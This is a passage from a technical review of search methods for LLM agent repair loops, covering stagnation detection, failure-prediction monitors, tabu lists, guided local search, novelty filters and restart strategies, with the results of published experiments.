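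The same question arises in evolutionary algorithms, which include genetic programming, but there researchers can calculate p. In *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, Rajabi and Witt (2020) used p to work out when a search should try larger changes, a method they call stagnation detection.

In their simplest algorithm, a solution is a string of n bits. At each step, the algorithm copies the string, flips each bit with probability r/n, and normally keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. The strength r is the average number of bits flipped, and it starts at 1. The algorithm counts the steps since the last strict improvement. It raises r by one and restarts the count when the number of failures exceeds:

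2 · (en/r)ʳ · ln(nR)

Here e is about 2.718 and R is the number of different scores a solution can have. Rajabi and Witt recommend setting R to at least n if that number is unknown. Any strict improvement resets r to 1 and the count to zero. Ties reset neither, so a search that only moves between solutions with equal scores still counts as failing.

The threshold follows from the same reasoning as the 14 misses. If flipping r particular bits would improve the score, a step with strength r makes that improvement with probability at least p = (r/(en))ʳ. The threshold is 2 ln(nR)/p steps, and the chance of missing the improvement for that many steps is at most 1/(nR)². The threshold includes R because the score may rise up to R times, and each rise starts a new wait in which an improvement could be missed.

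For strings of 100 bits with R = 100, the algorithm tries about 5,000 single-bit steps before raising the strength to 2, then about 340,000 two-bit steps before raising it to 3. The second wait is longer because there are far more pairs of bits than single bits. At either strength, the chance of missing an available improvement is at most one in 100 million.

A repair loop could follow the same pattern by making small edits first, asking for a larger change after k rounds without improvement, and returning to small edits after any gain. Similarly, reactive tabu search forbids recent moves for longer when solutions repeat. The numbers can't be reused, because nobody can calculate the chance that a language model will find the right edit, and 5,000 rounds would cost too much for most tasks. Asking for a larger change may also have no effect, as Siper and colleagues found for models they had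 not trained on measured distances.

Later work on the method shows the risk of permanently abandoning a step size. In *Stagnation Detection with Randomized Local Search*, Rajabi and Witt (2021) made the algorithm flip exactly k bits at each step instead of k on average. This was up to 2.7 times faster, but a search that missed an improvement by chance at the right k could move past it and never finish. *Stagnation Detection in Highly Multimodal Fitness Landscapes* (2021) explains that the first version was fast with high probability but had an infinite expected running time, so Rajabi and Witt added schemes to prevent this. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines the gradual increase with randomly chosen step sizes. A repair loop that has moved on to rewrites should likewise still try a small edit occasionally.

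### Monitors that learn from finished runs

A trained monitor can combine many weak signals. It learns from finished runs which patterns tend to come before a failure, and estimates the risk that a run in progress will fail. Researchers often rate monitors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scoring has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect monitor has 1.

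The alternative to a separate monitor that uses the least compute is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (2026) had models estimate this during a run and stopped the run when they said they could not. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest rate of false stops, at 6.6%. The models tended to stay too optimistic and recognise failure late.

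*AgentStop* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty instead. It is for agents that run on consumer devices, where failed runs waste electricity. Its classifier takes the ten smallest log-probabilities in the run, which mark where the model was most uncertain, along with other features such as repeated steps. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, its AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.7 during the first four or five steps. On short factual questions, it still cut wasted energy by 25% while reducing useful results by less than 5%. Stopping as early as possible sometimes increased the waste, because it also ended runs that would have succeeded, and the energy they had already used then counted as wasted.

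A monitor can also read the model's internal activations. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from the first round of interaction, when the agent's visible behaviour still showed little sign of it. They placed a check after each early round and set the limits so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, would pass every check. This saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally provide.

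A monitor that can predict failure after one round may be detecting that the task is hard, rather than that the run has gone badly and a new attempt could succeed. An AUROC computed over a mixture of easy and hard tasks doesn't distinguish between these two cases. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when it has to separate successful from failed runs of the same task by the same model.

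Trained monitors also raise false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), a monitor flagged only 4 of 169 sound runs by teams of agents. Three were mathematics problems in which a checking agent corrected itself. In one, the checker noted that the result was wrong because 13 did not equal the right answer, 11. One step later it redid the algebra and got 11. The monitor had apparently reacted to the first note. An agent that tests its own work will produce many such messages, so a monitor that treats every error as a bad sign penalises careful checking.

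### FailFast

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailFast, a monitor for agents that fix problems in existing software. The monitor is a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its input is the problem description, the thought, action and observation from each of the agent's last eight steps, and the latest step that changed the code, even if that step is older. Because it needs only this text, it works with models whose internals are hidden.

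The data came from 11 runs by Qwen3.6-27B on each of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The researchers used 350 problems for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. A run's final outcome is a weak signal for its intermediate steps, so they replayed the agent's commands and measured how many of the initially failing tests passed after each edit. The monitor learned to estimate both this progress and the outcome. It was also trained on pairs of runs, one successful and one failed, taken from the same problem at about the same stage, which rewarded it for recognising a bad run rather than a hard problem.

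At each step, FailFast calculates a risk from the monitor's forecast, the monitor's estimate of progress and the share of the step limit already used. If the risk is too high, the step counts as a vote to stop. FailFast ends the run after a set number of votes in total or a set number in a row, and it does not vote in the first 20 steps. Requiring several votes makes it less likely that a healthy run is stopped by mistake, because a monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If a single vote could end the run and each step had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 64% of healthy 50-step runs would end early.

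Wang and colleagues chose the limits to catch as many failing runs as possible at a given false-positive rate. They compared FailFast with AgentStop and with a rule that only counts steps. With Qwen3.6-27B, the results were:

| Target false-positive rate | Measure | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Failing runs caught | 30.5% | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| 5% | Tokens saved | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
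| 10% | Failing runs caught | 45.5% | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| 10% | Tokens saved | 28.0% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| 25% | Failing runs caught | 68.3% | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| 25% | Tokens saved | 49.0% | 37.2% | 33.7% |

At the 5% target, FailFast stopped 13.4% of all runs but saved 20.4% of the tokens. Failing runs tend to be long, and each later step uses more tokens because the agent rereads a growing history.

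Step counting, though simple, came within about four points of AgentStop on both measures at every target shown. For Qwen3.5-9B, all three methods caught about 35% of failures at the 5% target, but FailFast raised its alarms earlier and saved 15.7% of the tokens, compared with about 10% to 11% for the others. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate monitor should first show that it beats a step limit.

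The comparison is not entirely fair to AgentStop, which was designed to make one decision within the first ten steps. Wang and colleagues extended it to check throughout the run, and this improved its results in most cases.

Part of FailFast's success also seems to come from information about the problem and the elapsed time. Without the recent steps in its input, it still caught 44.9% of failures at a 15% target, compared with 58.1% for the full version and 40.7% for step counting. A monitor model almost seven times larger did no better. Without retraining, the same FailFast monitor caught 22.7% of failures on Gemini 3 Flash and saved 16.0% of tokens at the 5% target. These results all come from one benchmark and one simple agent framework, with at most 100 steps per run.

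### How an accurate alarm can still do harm

An alarm affects a run only through the software's response, which can spoil a run that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that intervened. Here, p is the agent's failure rate without intervention. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successes without intervention that become failures with it.

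The balance is the same as between repair and damage rates, but for whole runs instead of single rounds. The change in the success rate is the recoveries minus the disruptions:

p · r − (1 − p) · d

Intervention increases the number of tasks an agent completes when p · r exceeds (1 − p) · d, or equivalently when p > d/(r + d). Here p is the share of tasks the agent would fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. Suppose an agent would fail 30 tasks in 100, and intervention rescues 20% of the failures but spoils 10% of the successes. The agent gains 6 tasks and loses 7, so it completes one fewer overall. At these rates, intervention helps only agents that would fail more than a third of their tasks.

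Vasudev and colleagues trained a small monitor to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the context. They tested each intervention with the monitor's raw probabilities and with corrected ones, for a total of four variants. Each agent had 15 actions per task, and the monitor could intervene up to three times.

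| Benchmark | Model | Success without intervention | Success with the best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | about 38% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (household game) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
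| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The monitor did harm by interrupting agents that already had the right answer. Every disruption the researchers analysed occurred in a task that the agent solved within its first two steps when left undisturbed. One agent, asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, had the correct answer right away. The monitor intervened, the agent began to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

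Waiting longer before intervening does not reliably improve results. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step reduced the harm to Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, but its 53% success rate was still below the 57% it reached without intervention. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the benefit of intervening. Better prediction of failure would not help much either. Intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have produced a gain of 4 to 8 percentage points on HotPotQA.

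The researchers recommend measuring the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d on 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. In their own trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the failure rate was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.7 points. The best variant in the trial gained 4.7 points, and the best in the full test gained 2.8.

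The condition follows algebraically from the definitions, but the paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA do not fit its results. GLM-4.7 has 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which implies a clear gain, but no variant beat the baseline on either benchmark. MiniMax-M2.1 has 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which implies almost no change, but its success rate fell by at least 25 points on both benchmarks. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the published values of r and d. Chance also inflates r and d, because an agent that samples its output can fail a task once and solve it the next time without any intervention.

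If the software stops a run and makes no second attempt, r is zero, and any false alarm lowers the success rate. At the 5% target, FailFast's percentages correspond to stopping 67 of 500 runs, of which 51 were failing and 16 would have succeeded. This saves a fifth of the tokens but lowers Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%. Raising the success rate requires a way to rescue the 51 failing runs. RestartSmart, the second half of Wang and colleagues' system, is designed to do this.

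## Tabu memory and what an agent could forbid

An alarm can show that a run is cycling, but the loop still needs a rule for what to try next. Tabu search provides one: it keeps a list of recent solutions or changes and does not return to them for a set time. Fred Glover, who works on mathematical optimisation, introduced it in 1986 and described it in full in two papers in 1989 and 1990.

### One search, step by step

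At each step, the algorithm scores every neighbour of the current solution and excludes those on the tabu list. It moves to the best of the rest, even if it is worse than the current solution. It then adds the solution it just left to the list, where it stays for a number of steps called the tenure. The algorithm also stores the best solution found so far and returns it at the end, so moving to a worse solution takes time but doesn't lose the best one. An exception called the aspiration rule allows a forbidden move if it would lead to a solution better than the best found so far.

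Suppose a repair task has only four candidates. A and B have one error each, C has two and D has none. A single edit connects A with B, A with C, B with C, and C with D, in either direction. A greedy search that always moves to its best neighbour goes from A to B, because B has fewer errors than C. For the same reason it then goes back to A, and it alternates between the two forever. Banning the state just left is enough to break this cycle:

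| Current candidate | On the tabu list | Allowed neighbours (errors) | Next candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B (1), C (2) | B |
| B | A | C (2) | C |
| C | B | A (1), D (0) | D |

The search reaches D only because it accepts C, which is worse than both A and B. A search that accepted only improvements would have stopped at A.

### How long a ban should last

A tenure of one step works here because C leads straight to D. It would fail if another candidate, E, with three errors, sat between C and D. By the time the search reached C, the ban on A would have expired, and because A looks better than E, the search would return to A and keep cycling through A, B and C. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in paraphrasing, where a loop that had to avoid its last two versions settled into a three-step cycle. In this example, a tenure of two steps would ban both A and B at C, so the search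 would move to E and then to D.

A ban can also last too long. Suppose a search moves from A to B, where the only edit leads back to A, and the way to D runs from A through C. The search can return to A once the ban on A expires, but a permanent ban would trap it at B. In experiments with one tabu search algorithm, *Linking Search Space Structure, Run-Time Dynamics, and Problem Difficulty* (2011) found that problems became steadily harder as the tenure grew. It recommends the shortest tenure that still prevents stagnation.

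Nobody knows that tenure in advance, so Roberto Battiti and Giampietro Tecchiolli made it adjustable in their reactive tabu search of 1994. Their algorithm stores a hash of every solution it visits. It lengthens the tenure when a solution repeats and shortens it after a while without repeats. If many solutions keep coming back, it makes a series of random moves to leave the area. In the example with E, the first return to A would raise the tenure from one step to two, and the search would soon have to go through E. The method has also been used outside mathematics, for instance in *A Reactive Tabu Search Algorithm for Stimuli Generation in Psycholinguistics* (2007).

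### Whole solutions or their parts

A tabu list of whole solutions blocks only exact revisits, so trivial variants get past it. Tabu lists therefore more often hold attributes, the parts of a solution that a recent move added or removed. For example, when the averaging version of the median function replaced the sorted one, it removed the statement `return s[n // 2]`. Banning that statement would rule out every program that contains it, even if the model renamed variables elsewhere.

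The correct program also contains the banned code, because it returns `s[n // 2]` for lists of odd length. The aspiration rule is meant for such cases. The correct program passes three tests and the best earlier one passed two, so the search would accept it despite the ban. But the software has to run the tests on a forbidden candidate to discover this. Bans on exact programs need no aspiration rule if the verifier is deterministic, because a repeated program gets the same score as before and cannot beat the best.

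Besides this short-term list, a search can keep a long-term count of how often each attribute appears and steer away from the most common ones. *TESO Tabu Enhanced Simulation Optimization for Noisy Black Box Problems* (2025) describes such frequency counts alongside "elite" memory, a store of the best solutions found so far. *LineWalker* (2023), which searches for the best value of an unknown function, keeps short-term and long-term lists of the points it has sampled and blocks the area around each one for a number of rounds.

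A repair loop could count how often each function or file appears in its patches. In the experiment by Talukder and colleagues, this count would have shown that the agent was concentrating its edits near the line named in the error message, even when no two edits were the same.

### Penalties instead of bans

Guided local search, which Christos Voudouris developed in a doctoral thesis in 1997, makes old solutions less attractive without forbidding them. The designer chooses features that a solution may have, such as a particular statement in a program. Each feature i has a fixed cost cᵢ and a penalty pᵢ that starts at zero. The search minimises the sum of the real objective and the penalties:

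h(s) = g(s) + λ · (sum of pᵢ over the features present in s)

Here g(s) is the real score, such as the number of errors, and λ sets how much penalties count. Whenever the search reaches a local optimum of h, it adds one to the penalty pᵢ of the feature in that optimum with the highest cᵢ/(1 + pᵢ). The search therefore penalizes features with a high cᵢ first, but each penalty makes the next one on the same feature less likely.

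Suppose each candidate in the four-candidate example is its own feature and λ is 1. A is a local optimum, so its penalty rises and its total goes from one to two. The search moves to B, gets stuck there too, and penalises B. After at most two penalties each on A and B, it moves to C and then to D. A penalised statement can still appear in the final program if it removes enough errors, so this method doesn't need an aspiration rule. The choice of λ matters, because a small value takes many rounds to have any effect and a large one works like a ban.

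### What a repair loop could record

Glover's algorithm can list and score all the neighbours, whereas a model produces only the candidates it writes. A loop can approximate the method by requesting several proposals, discarding the forbidden ones, testing the others and continuing from the best. *Plum* (2023) uses an actual tabu list this way to search for better prompts. It creates new prompts by deleting, swapping, paraphrasing and adding text, scores them on example tasks, and removes old entries from the tabu list once it exceeds a set size.

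For program repair, the main decision is what an entry on the list should contain. It could be anything from the exact patch to the idea behind it:

| Entry | Example from the median task | What it misses | What it could wrongly block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program or patch | The full text of the averaging version | The same program with a variable renamed | Little, while the rest of the code is unchanged |
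| Code structure | Sort the list, then return one element | The same mistake written another way | A fix that changes only a number |
| Failure signature | Fails the first two tests, passes the third | The same wrong idea with different symptoms | Useful restructuring that has not yet changed any test result |
| Hypothesis about the cause | "The function should average the two middle elements" | Ideas that the agent does not state or rewords | A correct idea with a faulty or incomplete implementation |

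The hypothesis is the most tempting entry because forbidding it rules out the most programs, but it is also the riskiest. Averaging the two middle elements was right for lists of even length, so an agent that forbade it after the first failure could not have written the correct function. An entry such as "averaging for all lengths breaks lists of odd length" would have been safe, but writing it requires an accurate diagnosis.

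A failure signature is available only after the tests have run, so it cannot prevent the agent from testing a bad candidate. It is more useful as a sign that the agent should try a different approach. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses test behaviour this way. Its system, EvolRepair, keeps a population of candidates, groups them by behaviour, and uses the pattern of failed tests to decide whether to refine the current type of repair or explore a different one. It can therefore set an approach aside and return to it later.

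The software around the model should keep as much of this record as it can. *RunningTab* (2026) argues for this approach in agents that work with many files. Every file an agent opens passes through the software that runs its tools, so that software can log them all, while a model that keeps its own notes may leave some out. Patches and test results pass through the same software, so the model has to supply only the hypothesis.

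### Why a prompt is only a soft ban

The simplest way to implement a tabu list is to put it in the prompt, but the model can still write anything on the list, and seeing a failed candidate may even bias the model toward it. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) measured how well models avoid the items on such a list when repeats are easy to identify.

In one experiment, three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each tried to improve an agent that operates phone apps by choosing one of 40 named edits per round, for 30 rounds. Software tested each edit and kept it if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The prompt listed earlier edits, their scores and whether each was kept, but the models still used 28%, 32% and 63% of their valid rounds on combinations already evaluated in the same run. Those rounds produced no new information because the results were stored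 and could not change.

In a simpler test, Chen and colleagues showed the same models lists of rejected edits, mostly drawn at random, and the models chose a listed edit in only 5 of 180 cases. In their own loops, they did so in 329 of 924. The models had little reason to choose most of the edits on a random list, but the rejected edits in a loop are their own earlier choices. They still favoured those edits when the researchers removed the history from the prompt.

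The wording of the list greatly affected how often the models repeated rejected edits. On 120 states taken from these loops, they chose a rejected edit 30% of the time with the ordinary history. A neutral list of the same names changed little. Adding a sentence saying that these edits were already in use or had already failed lowered the rate to 9%. Also adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered it to 3%, but this further drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Reasoning also seems to help. On another 40 states, a reasoning model repeated a rejected edit in 2, while a related model without reasoning did so in 18.

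A 3% risk of a repeat in each of 30 independent rounds would give a 60% chance of at least one repeat. That may be acceptable when a round takes seconds, but less so when each test run takes hours.

### Enforcing a ban with software

Software outside the model can make a ban absolute by comparing each proposal with the list and asking for another if it matches. If each draft independently has probability q of being forbidden, the software needs 1/(1 − q) drafts on average to get an allowed one. At 68%, the highest rate of near-copies that Verma measured, that is about three drafts. At 99%, it would be 100. If the model always takes its most likely output, the software also has to add randomness or change the prompt after a rejection.

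Rejection also cannot add new candidates. It removes the forbidden ones and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. In the four-candidate example, banning A makes C the next choice, and C is a substantially different program. But models tend to return to a few familiar structures, so the next choice after a ban may be the same program with a renamed variable. An exact ban may then lead to a long series of such variants, each of which needs a test run.

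A tool can also refuse to carry out a forbidden action, as OpenClaw's detector does after enough identical calls. *TabTracer* (2026) builds such refusals into a system that answers questions about tables. The model suggests a short list of actions in order of preference. Software removes those that name a missing column, duplicate an earlier action or match a stored record of a bad action in the same state, then runs the first one left. Because the model suggests several actions at once, a refusal does not always require another call to it.

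Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested a hard ban by blocking failed commands as the model wrote. When the model has written all but the last token of a banned command, the software sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would be a mistake because the corrected command usually begins the same way. The method requires control over how the model generates text, which companies that sell access to models seldom offer.

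The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was tiny by current standards. It had up to six steps for each of 24 simulated office tasks, such as setting a reminder, and always took its most likely output:

| Treatment of a failed command | Tasks solved | Failed commands that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the prompt | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Left in, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
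| Left in, and blocked during writing | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replaced by a short description of the error | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Replaced and blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The block removed most repeats, and the model did not get around it by reordering a command's arguments. The few remaining repeats were malformed text rather than valid commands. Deleting the failure increased repeats because it restored the prompt that had produced the failed command.

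Yet the block did not help the model solve any more tasks. Gumaan points out that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a command, a problem no ban can correct. The written instruction did raise the success rate, though it is unclear from the experiment why, and its effect on repeats could be due to chance. A stronger model might make better use of the steps that a ban frees up, but 24 tasks with a model this small are not enough to tell.

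### When to allow a failed fix again

A failed test shows that a patch did not work in the code as it stood. Suppose a program has two faults, and its only test passes only when both are fixed. Patch X fixes one fault and patch Y the other. The loop applies X, the test fails, and the loop undoes X. The same happens with Y. If the tabu list records "X failed" without recording the state of the code, the loop can never combine the two patches. Nguyen and colleagues' checkpointing task has this form whenever two variables are missing from the checkpoint.

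A ban should therefore cover a patch together with the code it was applied to. *TabTracer* records each bad action with the state in which it failed, and Chen and colleagues count a repeat only if the model proposes the same edit for the same configuration. In a repair loop, the software could store a hash of the code with each failed patch, like the fingerprints that Gao and colleagues attached to test results. X would then be forbidden on the original program but allowed once Y is in place.

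This leaves the question of how much code the hash should cover. If it covers the whole project, a new comment in an unrelated file lifts every ban. If it covers only the lines that X changes, applying Y elsewhere lifts none, and the loop remains stuck. A reasonable compromise is to hash the files that the failing test runs, ignoring comments and layout. That would catch most relevant changes, but it could miss changes to settings, data or outside libraries that the program depends on.

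Some patches fail for reasons unrelated to the idea behind them, such as an edit that did not apply or a test machine that ran out of memory. Verifiers also sometimes give the wrong verdict. Both are reasons to let bans expire. Glover's scheme does this automatically by giving each ban a fixed tenure, which is a practical advantage over a permanent list of failures.

### What memories of failure have achieved

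Several recent papers describe systems that give the model a record of its mistakes, and claim that this prevents repeated exploration. Most of them measure whether the record improves the final result rather than whether it prevents repeats. *Enhancing Mathematical Problem Solving in LLMs through Execution-Driven Reasoning Augmentation* (Basarkar, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit argument about repeats. Its system, IIPC, solves a mathematical problem by writing a program, running it and revising it. Each time the model finds a flaw, it adds a short description of the mistake to a "reflection memory" that later prompts include.

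Basarkar and colleagues describe the next program as the one near the current program that minimises this sum:

L(output of p) + λ · Ψ(p, M)

L measures how bad the program's output is, M is the memory, and Ψ is a penalty for repeating a recorded mistake. The sum has the same form as the one in guided local search, but IIPC never calculates it, and the paper presents it only as a way of thinking about how memory influences the model.

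From this they derive an argument about "revisit regret", which counts how many of the first T rounds produce a program that the memory should have prevented:

R(T) = number of rounds t ≤ T in which pₜ lies in the region ruled out by Mₜ₋₁

They assume that the memory lowers the probability of such programs by at least a constant factor and that the model still explores alternatives. They conclude that the chance of a revisit falls as the memory grows, so regret builds up more slowly than without memory.

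The second half of that conclusion follows from the assumption, but the first does not. Suppose 30% of rounds would be revisits without memory, and memory cuts this to 10%. After 100 rounds there would be about 10 revisits instead of 30, but the rate would still be 10% in the last round. It could even rise, because every new entry expands what counts as a revisit. The assumption is also uncertain. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, showing the history made two models less likely to choose their rejected edits but made Mistral Small 3.2 more likely to.

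Basarkar and colleagues tested the memory's effect on accuracy by removing it from a simplified version of IIPC, but they did not count revisits. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on 1,483 problems from the MATH benchmark was 93.19% without the memory and 93.59% with it. On 933 competition problems, it was 60.77% without the memory and 61.52% with it. These gains amount to about six more problems solved on MATH and seven more on the competition set, each in a single run. Even if only one outcome in 20 changed between runs of the same system, two runs would typically differ by about seven problems on the competition set, so the gains may be due to chance.

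Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, report a clearer benefit in another setting. Their system rewrites the mathematical description of an optimisation problem so that standard software can solve it faster. After each attempt, a model records the condition in which it made a change, the strategy it used and the effect on solving time. Later prompts include relevant entries with a probability of 0.7, because always including them could keep the search in areas it has already explored. Omitting them some of the time plays a similar role to letting bans expire.

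Without the memory, the best description the system found for hard route-planning problems took 4.66 seconds to solve, compared with 3.95 seconds with it. For hard scheduling problems, the times were 16.3 and 15.4 seconds. Removing another component, which diagnoses why a description is slow, increased the times more in both cases. Yuan and colleagues say that the memory prevents the search from revisiting failed changes, but they did not measure repeats. The memory also stores successes, so the improvement could come entirely from reusing them.

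Distilling several failures into one record may help a little more than showing them in full. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) gave a fresh agent a structured record of what had failed in three earlier rounds and how to change its approach. The agent solved 47.4% of a set of scientific programming tasks, while three rounds of ordinary debugging, with the earlier code and output in the prompt, solved 44.7%. The record was also 28% shorter. However, the percentages match 18 and 17 out of 38, so if the set had 38 tasks, the difference was one task.

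Memory can also have side effects. When Ye and colleagues gave an agent the transcript of its failed attempt, repairs that passed the originally failing tests more often failed other tests that the reference fix passes. A loop that checks only the originally failing tests would record these repairs as successes.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) shows how easily chance can look like a benefit. Software reminded a small coding agent of its last finding whenever older text dropped out of its context. After the first 48 tasks, the agent had solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. Rerunning the same task changed the outcome about one time in five, so on a set of this size, two identical agents would typically differ by about four tasks. The experiment tested a reminder of findings, not a list of failures, but studies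 of failure memory on small task sets face the same noise.

### Filters that demand something new

A novelty filter rejects a new candidate that is too similar to earlier ones, whether or not those failed. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses one in a system that evolves programs, with language models making the changes. The system measures the cosine similarity between each new program and the others in its group. If the highest value exceeds 0.95, a second model judges whether the program is meaningfully different.

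They tested the filter on one task, placing 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting programs by similarity alone led to much better results than accepting everything, and adding the second model helped only a little more. The paper reports that its full system beat the previous best solution after evaluating 150 programs, but that result also depended on other components, such as how the system chose which programs to modify.

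An independent test found no such advantage. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, added five filters to 12 versions of a search system and ran them on five tasks, including packing 26 circles. One filter removed only exact duplicates, two used similarity thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, and two combined these thresholds with a judging model. The filters generally made the solutions more varied, but the average best score was higher with a filter than without one in only one of the 25 combinations of filter and task, and by far less than the margin of error. On circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one.

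The two studies may disagree partly because they count different resources. The filter in *ShinkaEvolve* is meant to avoid wasting evaluations on near-copies, and Lange and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of programs evaluated. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave every system the same number of tokens and applied the filters after evaluation, when choosing which solutions to keep. Their filters could make the search more varied but could not save evaluations. A novelty filter is therefore most likely to help where evaluations are slow and model output is cheap.

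Variety can also hinder a search. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that successful searches narrowed over time as well, because they were refining a good solution. In circle packing, a small change to one number may be the improvement the search needs, but a similarity filter is likely to reject it. This cannot explain the low average of 2.04 for the filter that removed only exact duplicates. That result may be chance, since its margin of error was 0.44. But even exact copies affect a search that picks its next starting point from a pool, because several copies of a good program make it more likely to be picked again.

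## Restarting, and what to carry over

A ban or a novelty filter changes what an agent tries next, but the agent stays in the same run, with the same code and history. A restart abandons that run and starts a new one. In a cold restart, the new run receives only the original task. In a warm restart, it also receives some of the old work, such as edits or notes.

### When a fresh start has better odds

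Suppose an agent has six rounds in total. Each time it starts, it spends the first round on set-up, such as reading the code, and cannot succeed in that round. Half of all starts are good, with a 0.4 chance of success in each later round. The other half are bad, perhaps because the agent misread the problem, and have a 0.02 chance in each later round.

One long run has five useful rounds. It succeeds 92% of the time from a good start (1 − 0.6⁵) and 10% of the time from a bad one (1 − 0.98⁵), for an average of 51%. Restarting after three rounds gives two runs with two useful rounds each. Each run succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one succeeds 56% of the time. Restarting after every two rounds lowers this to 51%, because set-up then takes up half of the rounds.

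Restarting after three rounds helps because failure is evidence of a bad start. After two useful rounds without success, the chance that the run is a bad one has risen from 50% to 73%. A new start would succeed within the last three rounds 34% of the time, even though it has to repeat the set-up, compared with 26% for continuing.

The same failures could also mean that the problem is hard. If half of the problems are easy (0.4 per round) and half are hard (0.02), whatever the start, a single run has exactly the same success rate in every round as before. But now restarting only wastes set-up rounds:

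| Plan for six rounds | Half of all starts are bad | Half of all problems are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One run of six rounds | 51% | 51% |
| Two runs of three rounds | 56% | 47% |
| Three runs of two rounds | 51% | 42% |

Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a hard task from a bad start. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* includes such data for Qwen3.6-27B, which attempted each of 150 software tasks eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28, so a restart would rarely have changed the outcome on those 105 tasks. For this agent, a failed run was more often a sign of a hard task than of a bad start.

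### Heavy-tailed run times

With no limit on rounds, a single run in the first version of the example takes 27 rounds on average, although half of all runs finish within six. Bad starts, which take 51 rounds on average, raise the overall average. Restarting after every three or four rounds lowers it to about eight.

Some search programs show a far more extreme version of this pattern. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied backtracking search, which builds a solution one choice at a time and undoes choices that lead to a contradiction. They had the program break ties between equally promising choices at random and ran it 10,000 times on one puzzle. The task was to complete an 11-by-11 grid so that every symbol appeared once in each row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5%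 had not finished after 100,000 backtracks.

They describe such run times with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a very long run falls only as a power of its length:

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

Here X is the number of backtracks, and C and α are constants. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (Gomes, Selman and Kautz, 1998), α was about 0.7 for scheduling a 12-team sports league. With that value, if the time limit is doubled, about 62% of the runs that hadn't finished by the old limit still won't finish by the new one. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average run length keeps jumping as more runs come in.

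Restarts remove this tail. If a share q of runs finishes before the cutoff, the chance that n runs in a row all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. The cutoff matters a great deal, though, as the results for a problem of planning package deliveries show:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
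| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

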